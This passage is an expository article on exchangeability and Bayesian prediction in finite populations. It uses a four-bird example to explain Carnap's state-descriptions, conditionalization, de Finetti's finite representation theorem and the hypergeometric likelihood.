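# Exchangeability in a finite population: how Bayesian reasoning goes from observed individuals to unobserved ones

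## What does the reasoner know at the start, and what is to be predicted?

Exchangeability is a symmetry in which a reasoner's probabilities stay the same when the names of individuals are swapped. Philosophers and statisticians use it to explain how someone who has examined a few members of a group can arrive at probabilities for the rest. The group is finite, like the birds on a small island or the balls in an urn. The reasoning is Bayesian, which means that probabilities represent degrees of belief and that evidence changes them according to a fixed rule. David Hume's problem of induction, whether anything justifies expecting the unobserved to resemble the observed, underlies the technical question.

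Much of the classical theory is about trials that can be repeated indefinitely, such as coin tosses. In *The Rule of Succession*, Zabell (1989) points out that this model fits badly when someone records the colors of ravens, tagging each bird after recording it. The number of ravens is finite, and no bird is recorded twice. Statisticians call this sampling without replacement, and everything that follows assumes it.

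### Four birds

Four birds are tagged A, B, C and D, and each is either black or not. The reasoner has seen that A and B are black, but she has not seen C or D. She wants to know how probable it is that C is black.

The example, apart from the birds, comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who spent the last three decades of his life on a logic of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, works through it with four individuals and one property.

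The four birds are the *population*. A tag is a *label*, which identifies one bird. Different labels belong to different birds, a convention that Carnap also adopted. If C were a second tag on bird A, the reasoner would already know whether C is black. Being black is the *property* she wants to predict, and the birds she has examined, A and B, are the *sample*. A *description* states whether each bird in the population is black; Carnap's term was "state-description". The *count*, written K, is the number of black birds in the whole population.

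Each of the four birds is either black or not black, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 descriptions. In the table, a capital letter stands for a black bird and a small letter for one that is not black, so ABcD means that every bird except C is black.

| Count K | Descriptions | Number of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ABCD | 1 |
| 3 | ABCd, ABcD, AbCD, aBCD | 4 |
| 2 | ABcd, AbCd, AbcD, aBCd, aBcD, abCD | 6 |
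| 1 | Abcd, aBcd, abCd, abcD | 4 |
| 0 | abcd | 1 |

Exactly one of these 16 descriptions is true. Seeing that A and B are black eliminates the twelve descriptions with a small a or a small b and leaves ABCD, ABCd, ABcD and ABcd. Deductive logic can do no more than this. In general, logical consequence excludes the hypotheses that conflict with the evidence but gives no grounds for favoring any of the others (Eagle 2023, *Probability and Inductive Logic*). C is black in two of the four remaining descriptions. Inferring from this that C has a probability of 1/2 of being black assumes that the four are equally probable, which is disputable.

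### Three directions of inference

The question about C is one of several the reasoner could ask about the same birds. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap sorted such questions by which individuals the evidence is about and which the hypothesis is about.

*Direct inference* goes from the population to a sample. Suppose that before the reasoner has looked at any of the birds, the person who tagged them tells her that exactly three are black. She may then ask how probable it is that A and B are both black.

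*Inverse inference* goes from a sample to the population. Once the reasoner has seen that A and B both have the property, the population count can only be 2, 3 or 4, and she wants a probability for each.

*Predictive inference* goes from a sample to further individuals, as in the question about C. Carnap considered it the most important kind of inductive inference. He also noticed that inverse inference is the special case in which the further individuals are the entire rest of the population. Once A and B are known to be black, asking for the count amounts to asking how many of C and D are black. Carnap also thought that a prediction doesn't have to rely on a general law. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, can bet on the color of the next one without considering whether all swans are white.

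This report follows Carnap's usage, but other authors use these names differently. In *Precise Credences*, Titelbaum calls a principle a "direct inference" principle if it takes a person from known frequencies or physical chances to a degree of belief in a single event. Williams, quoted in a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "inverse inference" for the step from the probability of q given p to the probability of p given q.

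### Putting probabilities on the table

Bird C's color is already fixed, so the probability that it is black measures how confident the reasoner is, given what she knows. Titelbaum calls these degrees of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, credences. In *Inductive Logic and Science*, Carnap contrasts probability in a related sense with statistical probability, which is a physical characteristic of a system. If a particular die shows an ace with probability 0.158, that is a fact about the die, and one tests it by throwing the die many times. The color of C involves no such repeated trials.

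Carnap took a probability to express a logical relation between hypothesis and evidence, whereas Titelbaum takes it to describe someone's state of mind. The arithmetic is the same on either view. On either view, too, as Carnap cautioned, "the probability of rain tomorrow is 1/5" is an incomplete statement until one adds the evidence, such as weather observations. Carnap also gave the number a practical meaning: if the probability of rain is 1/5, it would be unreasonable to bet on rain at odds higher than 1 to 4. So a reasoner who gives probability 1/5 to C's being black should risk no more than $1 for the chance to win $4.

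Degrees of belief must satisfy the axioms of probability. On a finite table, this means that each of the 16 descriptions gets a non-negative number, and the 16 numbers sum to 1. The probability of any other statement is the sum of the numbers on the descriptions that make it true, and a contradiction gets 0. Titelbaum notes that an assignment satisfies the axioms exactly when it has this form, so it is enough to work with the descriptions.

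For a first calculation, put 1/16 on every description. The choice has nothing to recommend it so far except short arithmetic. Four descriptions make it true that A and B are both black, so

P(A and B are black) = P(ABCD) + P(ABCd) + P(ABcD) + P(ABcd) = 4/16 = 1/4.

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with numbers that also apply to the birds. Suppose someone has credence 0.75 that C is black and 0.30 that C is not black, which sum to more than 1. Her credences make $75 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if C is black, and $30 an acceptable price for one that pays $100 if C is not black. If she buys both, she spends $105 and collects $100 whatever color C is, so she loses $5. Bayesians call such a set of bets a Dutch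 book, and credences that satisfy the axioms *coherent*.

The betting argument has two weaknesses. A person who hates the anxiety of gambling may reasonably refuse a bet at a price that matches her confidence, so her betting may not reflect her beliefs. A sure loss of money also seems to be a practical fault, while the axioms are supposed to be norms for belief. Some Bayesians therefore argue from accuracy instead, on the grounds that for any incoherent set of credences there is another set that is closer to the truth however things turn out. The dispute is more about how to justify the method than about the method itself, which most Bayesians accept.

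### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The reasoner wants a probability for C *given* that A and B are black. The conditional probability of X given Y is the share of Y's probability that falls on descriptions where X is true as well:

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y), provided that P(Y) is greater than 0.

With 1/16 on every description,

P(C is black | A and B are black) = (P(ABCD) + P(ABCd)) / P(A and B are black) = (2/16) / (4/16) = 1/2.

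She can work out this number before looking at any bird, by supposing that A and B will turn out black. Under a further norm, conditionalization, she should adopt it as her actual degree of belief once she has looked, provided she has learned only that A and B are black. To update the table, she sets the probabilities of the twelve eliminated descriptions to zero, then multiplies those of the remaining four by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Here the factor is 4, so each goes from 1/16 to 1/4. Using a common factor preserves the ratios between them. If she had thought ABCD twice as probable as ABcd beforehand, she would still think so afterwards, and rightly, since A and B are black in both descriptions and the observation therefore favors neither.

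Bayes' rule rearranges the same ratio. For a hypothesis H and evidence E that both have positive probability,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Let H be the hypothesis that the count is 3, and E the observation that A and B are black. Four of the 16 descriptions have count 3, so P(H) = 4/16. A and B are both black on two of those four, ABCd and ABcD, so P(E | H) = 1/2. P(E) is 1/4, as before. Hence

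P(K = 3 | E) = (1/2 × 4/16) / (1/4) = 1/2.

The same steps raise the probability of count 4 from 1/16 to 1/4 and lower that of count 2 from 6/16 to 1/4, and the three posterior probabilities sum to 1. The rule is useful because it lets us infer the population from the sample, P(H | E), using the probability of the sample given the population, P(E | H), which is often easier to find.

Bayes' rule follows from the probability axioms and the definition of conditional probability. Titelbaum observes that everyone agrees on this, including critics of Bayesianism. But people disagree about whether a reasoner ought to change her beliefs by conditionalizing.

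### Why the axioms give no answer for C

Suppose that she does conditionalize, and that her credences are coherent. The answer of 1/2 still came from the decision to put 1/16 on every description, and no axiom called for that. In general,

P(C is black | A and B are black) = (P(ABCD) + P(ABCd)) / (P(ABCD) + P(ABCd) + P(ABcD) + P(ABcd)),

and she may choose the four numbers on the right more or less as she likes. Pick any target t between 0 and 1. Leave 1/16 on each of the twelve descriptions that the observation will eliminate, which uses up 3/4 of the total. Of the remaining 1/4, put t/8 on each of ABCD and ABCd, where C is black, and (1 − t)/8 on each of ABcD and ABcd, where it is not. All 16 numbers are positive and they sum to 1. The probability for C after seeing A and B is (t/4) / (1/4), which is t.

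The probability for C beforehand, on the same assignment, is 6/16 + t/4, because C is black on six of the twelve descriptions that the observation will eliminate. Comparing the two figures gives the effect of seeing two black birds:

| Target t | P(C is black) before looking | P(C is black) after seeing A and B black |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A reasoner with the first assignment takes two black birds as a sign that the third bird, C, is also black. A reasoner with the second learns nothing about C from them, and a reasoner with the third takes them as a sign that C is not black. None of the three has made a mistake in logic or arithmetic, and none is vulnerable to a Dutch book of the kind described above.

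A larger sample does not settle the prediction by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology gives the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Coherence and conditionalization together are "too weak" to determine even whether she should become more or less confident that the next raven is black. That depends on her *prior*, the probabilities she held before seeing the evidence. Subjective Bayesians accept this and allow any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians look for further norms that would narrow the choice.

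Carnap had reached the same conclusion about the axioms in 1945, although he started from a slightly stricter rule that required a positive number on every description. (The construction above satisfies this rule whenever t is strictly between 0 and 1.) He wrote that the axioms determine no conditional probability except in special cases where the answer is 0 or 1, and that otherwise we can only use them to calculate further values once some values are given. In the special cases, logic alone determines the answer. For example, given that A and B are black, the probability that A is black is 1, and the probability that the count is 0 is 0. Carnap concluded that the axioms alone are "quite useless" for application and need additional rules.

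The reasoner is also free to treat the two unseen birds differently. The assignment that gives C a probability of 0.9 gives D a probability of (0.1125 + 0.0125) / 0.25 = 0.5, although she has seen neither bird and has the same information about both.

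## What does it mean to call the individuals exchangeable?

The reasoner who gave C a probability of 0.9 and D a probability of 0.5 broke no axiom, but her numbers look arbitrary because she had the same information about both birds. Exchangeability rules out such arbitrary differences. Individuals are *exchangeable* for a reasoner when no permutation of their labels changes the probability of any description.

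The simplest permutation swaps two labels. Swapping C and D turns ABCd, where C is black and D is not, into ABcD. If the birds are exchangeable, these two descriptions have the same probability. The reasoner above gave them 0.1125 and 0.0125, so the birds were not exchangeable for her.

For the general definition, let X_i be 1 if individual i has the property and 0 if it does not. As Zabell defines the term, N individuals are exchangeable if

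P(X_1 = e_1, X_2 = e_2, ..., X_N = e_N) = P(X_1 = e_σ(1), X_2 = e_σ(2), ..., X_N = e_σ(N))

for every sequence e_1, ..., e_N of zeros and ones and every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to N. The left side is the probability of one description. On the right, the same zeros and ones go to the individuals in a different order. Four birds have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 permutations, including the one that leaves every label in place, and the equation has to hold for all of them.

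### What this does to the sixteen descriptions

Together, these equations require descriptions with the same number of black birds to be equally probable. For example, in ABCd, D is the only bird that is not black. Swapping D with C gives ABcD, swapping D with B gives AbCD, and swapping D with A gives aBCD. So the four descriptions with count 3 must be equally probable.

Exchangeability makes any two descriptions with the same number of black birds equally probable. Pairing the black birds in one description with the black birds in the other, and the remaining birds likewise, gives a permutation that turns the first description into the second. A permutation cannot change the count, because it only moves colors from bird to bird. Exchangeability therefore does not determine whether two descriptions with different counts are equally probable.

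So the birds are exchangeable exactly when all descriptions with the same count have the same probability. *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference* (Rougier, 2015) states that, for exchangeable individuals and any number of categories, the probability of a description depends only on its histogram, the number of individuals in each category. De Finetti's representation theorem for finite populations builds on this fact.

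The 16 probabilities must sum to 1, so without exchangeability the reasoner has 15 free choices. Exchangeability leaves her four, because she chooses only a total probability for each of the five counts, and these totals must also sum to 1. If w_k is the total for count k, each of the four descriptions with count 3 gets w_3/4, and each of the six with count 2 gets w_2/6.

### A judgment about evidence

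Suppose the reasoner knows exactly the same things about A and B. Then swapping their names turns any argument from her information that A is black into an equally good argument that B is black. If she still gave the two conclusions different probabilities, the difference could only come from the tags, which are no evidence about color unless, say, the tagger assigned them by color.

Carnap compared this with deductive logic, where names make no difference to what follows from what. "A and B are black" implies "B is black", just as "C and D are black" implies "D is black". He wanted inductive logic to treat individuals alike too. The probability that D is black, given that A and B are black and C is not, should equal the probability that C is black, given that A and D are black and B is not. Carnap thought that nearly all earlier writers had assumed this without stating it. They wrote theorems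 that derived the probability that another thing has a property from how many things had been observed and how many of those had it, and never asked which things those were.

The reasoner can know a great deal about the birds and still call them exchangeable. She may know that they all hatched on the island, that most birds of their species are black, and that at least one of the four is not, because none of these facts favors one tag over another.

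Many older defenses of equal probabilities appealed to ignorance, and Zabell recounts the objections they met. Anyone who understands the words that describe an event already knows something about it. John Maynard Keynes asked whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true. Johannes von Kries and others replaced ignorance with what they called the principle of cogent reason, under which alternatives are equally probable when we have knowledge about them and that knowledge is symmetrical among them. Zabell finds that the best statements of this principle come close to tautology. Even so, the principle describes the reasoner's situation better than the claim that she knows nothing.

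Birds can be exchangeable for a reasoner even if she is sure that they differ in age, weight and color. Suppose she knows that exactly two of the four birds are black but has no idea which two. She assigns probability 1/6 to each of the six descriptions with two black birds and zero to the other ten. The birds are then exchangeable for her, although she knows that they are not all the same color.

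Whether the same four birds are exchangeable also depends on what the observer knows. If a warden knows that D's parents were pale, D is not exchangeable with the others for him, but it may be for a visitor who knows nothing about the parents. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate this with an urn of unknown composition from which someone draws balls, returning each ball before the next draw. An exchangeable assessment gives the same probabilities as an experiment in which someone first picks the composition at random, but in fact the composition was fixed all along and the observer just didn't know it. On their reading, which they trace to de Finetti, exchangeability expresses an agent's information and is not a physical property of the sequence.

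A judgment of exchangeability can also change as the reasoner learns more. Once she has seen that A is black, A and C are no longer exchangeable for her, because she knows A's color but not C's. C and D are still exchangeable, because descriptions such as ABCd and ABcD remain equally probable after conditionalization if they were equally probable before.

### Equal probabilities for birds, pairs and predictions

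A is black in eight descriptions: one with count 4, three with count 3, three with count 2 and one with count 1. The same is true of B, C and D. Since descriptions with the same count are equally probable, every bird has the same prior probability of being black:

P(A is black) = w_4 + (3/4) w_3 + (1/2) w_2 + (1/4) w_1.

This is also the proportion of black birds that the reasoner expects in the population.

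Pairs work the same way. Two given birds are both black in the one description with count 4, in two of the four with count 3, and in one of the six with count 2. So for each of the six pairs, the probability that both birds are black is w_4 + w_3/2 + w_2/6. In general, as Rougier puts it, beliefs about any subset of the population are the same as beliefs about any other subset of the same size. The members of any subset are also exchangeable.

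The predictive probabilities follow by division:

P(C is black | A and B are black) = (w_4 + w_3/4) / (w_4 + w_3/2 + w_2/6).

The formula for D is identical, so the reasoner can no longer be confident about C and undecided about D when she has seen neither. It also doesn't matter which of the observed birds were black. The probability that C is black is the same whether she saw that A is black and B is not, or that B is black and A is not.

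Exchangeability makes her give C and D the same probability of being black, but it doesn't determine what that probability is. If she puts 0.6 on count 4 and 0.4 on count 2, the formula gives 0.9 for both C and D. If she puts all the probability on count 2, it gives 0 for both, because A and B are then the only two black birds.

Checking single birds and pairs is not enough to establish exchangeability. Suppose she puts 3/32 on each of the eight descriptions in which one or three of A, B and C are black, and 1/32 on each of the other eight. Every bird then has probability 1/2 of being black, and every pair has probability 1/4 of being black together. But once she sees that A and B are black, C has probability 3/4 of being black and D has probability 1/2. The definition excludes this assignment because it requires the symmetry to hold for complete descriptions, and ABCd has probability 3/32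 while ABcD has 1/32, although both describe three black birds.

### Exchangeable birds need not be independent

Two birds are *independent* for the reasoner if learning the color of one would not change her probability for the other. People often run this together with exchangeability, perhaps because repeated tosses of a coin with a known bias have both features. The birds can have one without the other. Suppose the reasoner gives each of the five counts a total of 1/5:

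| Count K | Total probability | Number of descriptions | Probability of each description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 4 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 6 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 4 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |

Descriptions with the same count are equally probable, so the birds are exchangeable. Each bird has probability 1/2 of being black. If they were independent, A and B would both be black with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but the table gives

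P(A and B are black) = 1/5 + 2/20 + 1/30 = 1/3.

So P(B is black | A is black) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Seeing one black bird raises the probability that any other bird is black from 1/2 to 2/3.

It may seem odd that the order should make no difference when every observation changes the probabilities for the next one. Zabell works out an example with these same totals. Suppose she looks at A, B, C and D in turn, and all are black except B. Multiplying the probability of each observation given the earlier ones yields

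P(AbCD) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20.

If D is the exception instead, every factor after the first is different:

P(ABCd) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20.

The products are equal. She gives a non-black bird a lower probability after three black birds than after one, but she gives the black birds a higher combined probability when the non-black bird comes later, and the two differences cancel.

Fortini and Petrone stress that such observations are dependent in the probability assessment, because each carries information about the others, but that this does not make them physically dependent, so one bird's color need not affect another's. They add that a Bayesian who wants to learn from a random sample can't assume independence, because the sample would then leave the probability for the next observation unchanged.

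Birds can also be both exchangeable and independent, as they are when every description has probability 1/16. Their independence is why seeing that A and B were black left the probability that C is black at 1/2. Birds can also be independent without being exchangeable. A reasoner might give A a 0.9 probability of being black and each of the others 0.5, then multiply the birds' separate probabilities to get the probability of each description. Observing one bird would then not change her probabilities for the others, but swapping the labels A and B would change the probabilities of some descriptions.

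### Must the reasoner accept the symmetry?

The English logician William Ernest Johnson stated the condition in 1924 and called it the "Permutation-Postulate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Problem of Induction*, following Zabell, credit him with the definition and with some results that anticipate Carnap's. *A study of some early investigations into exchangeability* (1985) also discusses work by J. Haag, beginning in 1924, and by de Finetti, beginning in 1928.

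Johnson postulated that, for given numbers of each kind, every order in which they might turn up is "as likely as any other", whatever orders one has already observed. If the reasoner examines four birds one by one and three turn out to be black, the one that isn't black is as likely to be the first bird as the second, third or fourth.

According to Zabell, Johnson's postulate changed an old debate about applying probability to nature, which had seemed to require that observing nature be like drawing balls from an urn. William Stanley Jevons had called nature an infinite ballot-box, while Auguste Comte had dismissed applying probability to nature as a "philosophical aberration". With Johnson's postulate, nobody has to decide whether ravens are like balls in an urn, because the analogy holds to the extent that one judges the instances exchangeable.

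De Finetti made that judgment the basis of his theory of induction. According to Zabell, de Finetti's analysis, published in full in 1937, uses neither a principle of indifference nor unknown chances. For de Finetti, probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, which may or may not be symmetric. Zabell agrees, writing that alternatives are equally probable "when we judge them to be so". Such judgments are inputs to the calculation and cannot be derived from the syntax of a language.

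Carnap's position was stronger. He called a probability assignment *symmetrical* if it gives equal values to any two descriptions that differ only by a permutation of names, and he saw "good and even compelling reasons" to require symmetry. He thought an assignment without it could hardly be acceptable as a measure of how far evidence supports a hypothesis, because the names of individuals are alike in their logical features. He noted that the five counts are not alike in this way, so there is no similar logical argument for making them equally probable.

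Carnap's successors in pure inductive logic, who study what a rational agent with no prior knowledge should believe, kept the requirement. Landes, Paris and Vencovská (2008), in *Language Invariance and Spectrum Exchangeability in Inductive Logic*, call it the Constant Exchangeability Principle, where a "constant" is a name for an individual. Under this principle, two sentences without "all" or "some" must have the same probability if replacing distinct names with distinct names turns one into the other. For example, "A is black and B is not" must be as probable as "D is black and A is not". They describe this as the most basic principle proposed for such an agent. Yet they think of probabilities as subjective degrees of belief in de Finetti's sense, so one can hold that view of probability and still think rationality demands the symmetry.

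Carnap would not have made an exception to symmetry for the warden who knows that D's parents were pale. He held that only differences stated in the evidence or the hypothesis should affect the result. On his view, the warden should start from a symmetrical assignment covering parentage as well as color, and then conditionalize on what he knows about D's parents. A subjectivist can let the warden start with an assignment that already treats D differently. The two approaches may well give the same probabilities, in which case Carnap and the subjectivist disagree only about when to take the information about D's parents into account.

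Carnap and the subjectivists really disagree about someone who favors C over D and has no information to explain it. Carnap would say that she has misjudged what her evidence supports. A subjectivist can ask whether she has overlooked something she knows, and can decline to share her opinion. But if she insists, and her probabilities are coherent, the subjectivist can't say that she has broken a rule.

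Zabell's objection to Carnap is that we have no ultimate language that matches reality, so choosing a language introduces a subjective element. This is a strong objection to giving equal probabilities to every category a language happens to mark, but a weaker one to treating names symmetrically, because permuting the names doesn't change the list of properties. The choice of language still matters to some extent, since someone has to decide whether the individuals are birds or, say, nests.

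Rougier treats the symmetry as a different kind of choice. He writes that declaring a population exchangeable means choosing to ignore everything about it except the values collected in the sample. The warden could do this by setting aside what he knows about D's parents and giving D the same probability as any other unobserved bird. Rougier considers the choice often expedient and sometimes equitable, and thinks we should welcome the resulting restrictions instead of calling them unrealistic. The choice is sensible for a survey whose readers want to know what the sample alone supports, but it would be a poor one for a bet on D, because the warden would be ignoring information relevant to D's color.

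## Why is it enough to know how many, and not which?

If the birds are exchangeable, the reasoner only has to decide how probable each count is, because the descriptions with that count share its probability equally. Her probabilities for the possible counts, w_0, w_1, ..., w_N, are her *count prior*. According to the finite representation theorem, every exchangeable assignment of probabilities comes from exactly one count prior in this way.

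### The theorem and its proof

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k individuals out of N, which is also the number of descriptions with count k. For the four birds, C(4, 3) = 4 and C(4, 2) = 6.

An urn holds N balls, k of them black. Someone draws them all at random, one by one, without replacement. The first ball gives the color of the first bird, the second ball the color of the second bird, and so on. Every arrangement of the k black balls is equally probable, so each description with count k has probability 1/C(N, k), and all other descriptions have probability 0. We call this assignment H_k.

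Suppose now that N individuals are exchangeable, and let w_k be the probability that the count is k. Then for every description d,

P(d) = w_0 H_0(d) + w_1 H_1(d) + ... + w_N H_N(d).

No other weights give the same probabilities. Conversely, any non-negative weights that sum to 1 produce an assignment under which the individuals are exchangeable.

Zabell proves the formula in a few lines. Exactly one count is the true one, so P(d) is the sum, over all counts k with positive probability, of P(d | K = k) × w_k. Exchangeability makes the C(N, k) descriptions with count k equally probable, so given that count each has probability 1/C(N, k), which is what H_k assigns. A description has only one count, so only one term of the sum can be positive. If d has count k, the formula reduces to

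P(d) = w_k / C(N, k).

The weights are unique because summing the probabilities of all descriptions with count k gives the weight on H_k, so that weight must equal the probability of count k. The converse holds because the formula gives descriptions with the same count the same probability.

Zabell also describes a procedure that would generate these probabilities. A reasoner has N + 1 urns of N balls each, with no black balls in the first, one in the second, and so on up to N. The reasoner picks the urn with k black balls with probability w_k, then draws all its balls at random. For the four birds, this takes five urns. A reasoner who gives count 3 a probability of 0.6 picks the urn with three black balls with that probability, so ABCd has probability 0.6/4 = 0.15.

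The contents of the urns are the same for everyone, and a person's opinions affect only the weights. So if two people both regard the birds as exchangeable, any disagreement about the colors, including C's, must come from a disagreement about the count.

Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti’s Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, prove the theorem geometrically. They treat the exchangeable assignments as a solid figure whose corners are the urn assignments H_k. A corner is a point that is not a mixture of two other points in the figure. For the four birds, suppose H_2 were a mixture of two exchangeable assignments. Both would have to give probability 0 to every description that has probability 0 under H_2, which leaves only the six descriptions with count 2. Exchangeability would make those six equally probable, so both assignments would be H_2 itself, and H_2 is therefore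 a corner. No description is possible under two different urns, so the five corners are linearly independent and the weights of any mixture of them are unique.

De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2009), in *Exchangeable lower previsions*, call this result well known and trace it to de Finetti. But Carlier, Friesecke and Vögler (2021), in *Convex geometry of finite exchangeable laws and de Finetti style representation*, thought the urn picture had still not received the attention it deserved. Much of the literature had instead tried to write finite exchangeable sequences as mixtures of independent trials, which can require negative weights.

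Carlier and colleagues show that the weights are unique when the probabilities cover the whole population. Probabilities for only some of its members can leave the weights open. Compare two count priors for the four birds:

| Count prior | w_0 | w_1 | w_2 | w_3 | w_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Both priors give probability 1/4 to A, B and C all being black, and 1/12 to A and B being black while C is not. They give the same probability to every statement about any three of the birds, but can differ on statements about all four. If A, B and C turn out to be black, the probability that D is black is 4/5 under the first prior and 1 under the second, because the second rules out exactly three black birds.

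Carlier and colleagues also explain how to recover the weights by sampling. If the same exchangeable process generated many complete populations independently, the proportion with count k would converge to w_k. A reasoner with a single island of four birds can't do this. For her, w_k is a degree of belief about one count. She could learn that count by examining all four birds, but she wouldn't learn whether her prior was a good one.

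### How many numbers the reasoner still has to choose

For the four birds, exchangeability reduced the reasoner's free choices from 15 to four. For N individuals and one property, it reduces them from 2^N − 1 to N, so the reduction grows quickly with N.

| Individuals | Free choices without exchangeability | Free choices with exchangeability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
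| 100 | about 1.27 × 10^30 | 100 |

The theorem also covers individuals of more than two kinds. Suppose each bird is black, white or brown. A histogram then replaces the count. For instance, the histogram (2, 1, 1) stands for two black birds, one white and one brown. There are 4!/(2! × 1! × 1!) = 12 descriptions with this histogram, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Each has one twelfth of the histogram's probability.

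Rougier gives the number of possible histograms for N individuals and s kinds as C(N + s − 1, s − 1). Four birds of three colors have C(6, 2) = 15 histograms, which leaves 14 free choices instead of 3^4 − 1 = 80. Rougier also imagines a mayor who wants to know how happy the voters are on a five-point scale. With only 100 voters, there are 4,598,126 possible histograms, far fewer than the roughly 7.9 × 10^69 descriptions but still too many for anyone to consider one by one. Rougier presumes that the vast majority of analysts have only qualitative beliefs about such a population.

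Merging kinds can make the number of histograms manageable again. If the birds are exchangeable with respect to three colors, they are also exchangeable when the reasoner records only whether each is black. The probability that exactly two of the four birds are black is the sum of the probabilities of the histograms (2, 2, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 2).

### The probability of a sample, given the count

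The formula so far covers complete descriptions, but the reasoner usually sees only some of the birds. Suppose she examines n named birds and finds that r particular ones have the property and the other n − r do not. We then need the probability of this result if k birds in the whole population have the property.

Any description that fits both the result and the count must place the remaining k − r positive cases among the N − n individuals she has not examined. There are C(N − n, k − r) ways to do this, and given the count each description has probability 1/C(N, k). Hence

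P(this result | K = k) = C(N − n, k − r) / C(N, k).

The probability is 0 if the population has fewer than r positive cases or fewer than n − r negative ones.

When A and B are both black, n = 2 and r = 2. The formula gives C(2, 0)/C(4, 2) = 1/6 for count 2, C(2, 1)/C(4, 3) = 1/2 for count 3, and C(2, 2)/C(4, 4) = 1 for count 4. Each number is the proportion of descriptions with that count that are consistent with the observation. The observation can therefore favor a high count even though it does not favor any one of the consistent descriptions over another.

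With several kinds, the reasoner divides the number of ways the remaining individuals can complete the histogram by the number of descriptions that have it. Suppose she knows that two of the birds are black, one is white and one is brown. Twelve descriptions have this histogram. In two of them A is black and B is white, because C and D can then be black and brown in either order. The probability that A is black and B is white is therefore 2/12 = 1/6.

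Sometimes she wants the probability that *some* r of the n examined individuals have the property, whichever they are. There are C(n, r) such results, all equally probable, so she multiplies by that number:

P(r of the n | K = k) = C(n, r) × C(N − n, k − r) / C(N, k).

This is the *hypergeometric distribution*, which textbooks usually derive from drawing balls at random without replacement. Suppose six of ten birds are black, and the reasoner examines four of the ten. The probability that a particular three of the four are black and the other is not is C(6, 3)/C(10, 6) = 20/210, or about 0.095. The probability that exactly three of the four are black is four times as large, 80/210, or about 0.381.

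The textbook way to get 80/210 is to count the possible samples. There are 210 ways to choose four birds out of ten, and 20 × 4 = 80 of them contain three of the six black birds and one of the four others. The calculation above instead keeps the sample fixed and counts the 210 ways to place six black birds among ten labels. The two methods always give the same probability.

### No lottery is needed

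Despite this agreement, the formula does not require anyone to have drawn the birds at random, according to Iglesias, Loschi and colleagues (2009) in *A note on extendibility and predictivistic inference in finite populations*. They write that the hypergeometric term results "exclusively from the exchangeability assumption". They do not assume that anyone drew the sample without replacement, only that it is available to the reasoner. Even if a lottery selected the sample, they consider the lottery irrelevant, because the only uncertainty is about the individuals' values.

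Suppose the warden has told the reasoner that exactly three of the four birds are black. She examines A and B because they are nearest the path. If the birds are exchangeable for her, even once she knows where they are sitting, the probability that both are black is 1/2. A lottery that picked two of the four birds at random would also find two black ones with probability 1/2. Her probability reflects her ignorance of which bird is not black, while the lottery's could come entirely from the random draw. She would be wrong to treat the birds as exchangeable if, say, she believed that black birds were bolder and sat closer to people.

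Choosing the sample by lottery is also not enough to support an inference about the unobserved birds. Iglesias and colleagues object that the classical theory of survey sampling, in which the sampling plan is the only source of randomness, makes the likelihood flat. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and it is flat when it is the same for every hypothesis that the data have not excluded. A fair lottery for two of the four birds gives each of the six pairs a probability of 1/6. If it picks A and B, and both are black, this result had probability 1/6 under each of the descriptions ABCD, ABCd, ABcD and ABcd. If the reasoner has no probabilities for the descriptions themselves, the lottery gives her no reason to prefer any of the four.

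This objection is a good one when the reasoner records the tags and wants a probability for C. Lotteries are still useful, because they can make exchangeability a reasonable judgment when the reasoner would otherwise suspect that the birds in view are unusual.

Iglesias and colleagues conclude that the prior and the likelihood both come from the reasoner's judgments about the birds, although people often treat the likelihood as separate from the prior and more objective. She begins with a single assignment of probabilities to the descriptions, which includes both the count prior and the probability of a sample given the count. The count itself is a fact about the birds that she could check by examining them all, unlike an unobservable parameter such as the chance that a bird of this species is black.

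People who accept exchangeability can disagree about the weights w_k, but they must agree on the probability of a sample given the count, because it does not contain those weights. This holds even for someone who cannot settle on exact weights. De Cooman and colleagues study people whose highest buying price for a bet is below their lowest selling price. They prove that if such a person's opinions are exchangeable, her opinions about the count completely determine them.

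Suppose the reasoner is sure that at least two of the birds are black but has no view on whether there are two, three or four. The probability that A and B are both black is exactly 1/6 if two birds are black, 1/2 if three are, and 1 if all four are. Her probability for the pair can therefore lie anywhere from 1/6 to 1, and all of this vagueness comes from the count. She would buy a ticket that pays $100 if both are black for anything below about $16.67, but she would not sell one for less than $100.

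### Named evidence and counted evidence

Suppose the reasoner wants to predict whether bird D is black and can receive either of two reports about the other birds, A, B and C. The first lists A and B as black and C as not black. The second gives only the number of black birds among the three, which is two. The first report is more informative, but D has the same probability of being black given either one.

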